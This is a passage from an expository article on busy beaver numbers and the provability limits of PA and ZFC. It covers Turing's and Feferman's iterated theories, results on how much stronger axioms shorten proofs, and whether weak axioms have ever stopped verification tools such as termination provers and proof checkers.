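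The true limit may therefore be much lower. ZFC can prove the value of S(5), so the first value it cannot prove lies somewhere from S(6) to S(215). Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC cannot prove the value of S(20) and PA cannot prove the value of S(10). After contributors found longer-running six-state machines, he wrote in the comments on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that these estimates should probably be lowered, but that he had no real idea where the limit lies.

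S(n) is an incomplete measure too. If we add the true value of S(215) to PA as an axiom, the new theory can prove that ZFC is consistent by tracing S(215) steps of the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) shows that a theory much weaker than PA is enough for this argument. But PA with the added axiom still cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, because the value of S(215) only adds information about which machines never halt.

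### Moving to a stronger theory

Anyone who trusts a theory T also has reason to believe that T is consistent. In 1939 Turing studied what happens if we add this belief as an axiom and repeat the process. The sequence starts with PA, and each later finite stage adds an axiom stating that the previous stage is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the consistency of stage ω, and so on through larger ordinals.

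Turing proved that for every program p that never stops, some version of stage ω + 1 proves it. The proof uses a trick:

1. To state that stage ω is consistent, we need a program that lists its axioms. Many different programs can do this.
2. Choose one that lists the right axioms as long as p is running, but makes the list contradictory if p ever stops.
3. Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that the list is consistent. It follows that p never stops.

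But to know that this program lists the right axioms, we must already know that p never stops, so the trick doesn't help us find out whether p stops.

In 1962, Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statement added at each stage with a stronger principle. Under this principle, if the previous theory proves a property for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on, then every natural number has that property. Adding it to PA once is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem, since PA can prove that it has a proof of the theorem for each starting number. Feferman showed that every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage, but again only if the stages are described in the right way.

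No computable rule can always choose the right axioms to add. A program can list every axiom that such a rule will ever add, so those axioms form a single formal theory. If they are all true, the theory is sound, but at least one program never stops and the theory cannot prove that it never stops. Mathematicians who accept an axiom such as the existence of subtle cardinals rely on judgment, and they could be wrong.

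### Shorter proofs

Stronger axioms can also enormously shorten the proofs of some statements that a theory can already prove, as Gödel observed in 1936. For a theory T, consider the statement "T has no proof of this statement with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If T is consistent, the statement is true, because a shorter proof would let T prove both the statement and its negation. T can prove the statement by checking and ruling out every shorter proof, but that proof has at least 10^100 symbols. Adding the consistency of T as an axiom reduces the proof to a few pages.

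No computable function limits how much longer the proofs in T can be. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short argument for this in 1971:

1. Let A be a statement that T cannot prove, such as its own consistency. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a short proof for every statement B.
2. Suppose we could calculate a limit on the length of T's proof of "A or B", whenever T has one. We could then find out whether T proves it by checking every proof up to that length.
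3. T proves "A or B" exactly when T with the extra axiom "not A" proves B. We could therefore decide which statements follow from that theory.
4. This is impossible for any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic.

The busy beaver project shows how much an axiom can shorten a proof. A proof that recorded every step of the record-holding six-state machine would not fit in the observable universe, so contributors use induction to prove rules that skip many steps at once.

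### Have weak axioms ever stopped a practical tool?

No published diagnosis appears to attribute a failed verification run to the limits of PA or ZFC. Those limits cannot be the cause for most software, because even a weak theory can prove, by checking every state, whether a program with fixed memory stops or reaches an error. Stronger axioms could only make that proof shorter.

Many tools work with less than Peano arithmetic (PA). An SMT solver, for example, normally doesn't use induction on its own, which is one reason verifiers need loop invariants. But PA already includes the induction that the solver lacks.

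Term rewriting comes closest to a real case, although people designed the systems involved to go beyond PA. Researchers wrote the hydra game as a small set of rewriting rules, and for years no automatic termination prover could handle it. Any method that PA can prove correct must fail on such a system, because its success would give a proof of termination in PA, and none exists. In 2013 Sarah Winkler, Harald Zankl and Aart Middeldorp extended a prover with functions whose values are ordinals, and it proved termination for both the hydra and Goodstein's sequences.

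Verifying a proof checker also requires stronger assumptions. A proof that a Lean checker never accepts a false statement implies that Lean's axioms are consistent, which Lean cannot prove from those axioms. The verified checkers used on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore rely on an extra assumption about set theory.

Other attempts could also be failing because the axioms are too weak, without anyone noticing. Showing this requires a proof that the theory cannot prove the claim, and the known methods for finding one work mainly for statements that encode consistency or involve extremely fast growth. Nobody has shown that PA is too weak to decide whether Antihydra or any other six-state holdout halts, or knows how to rule that out.
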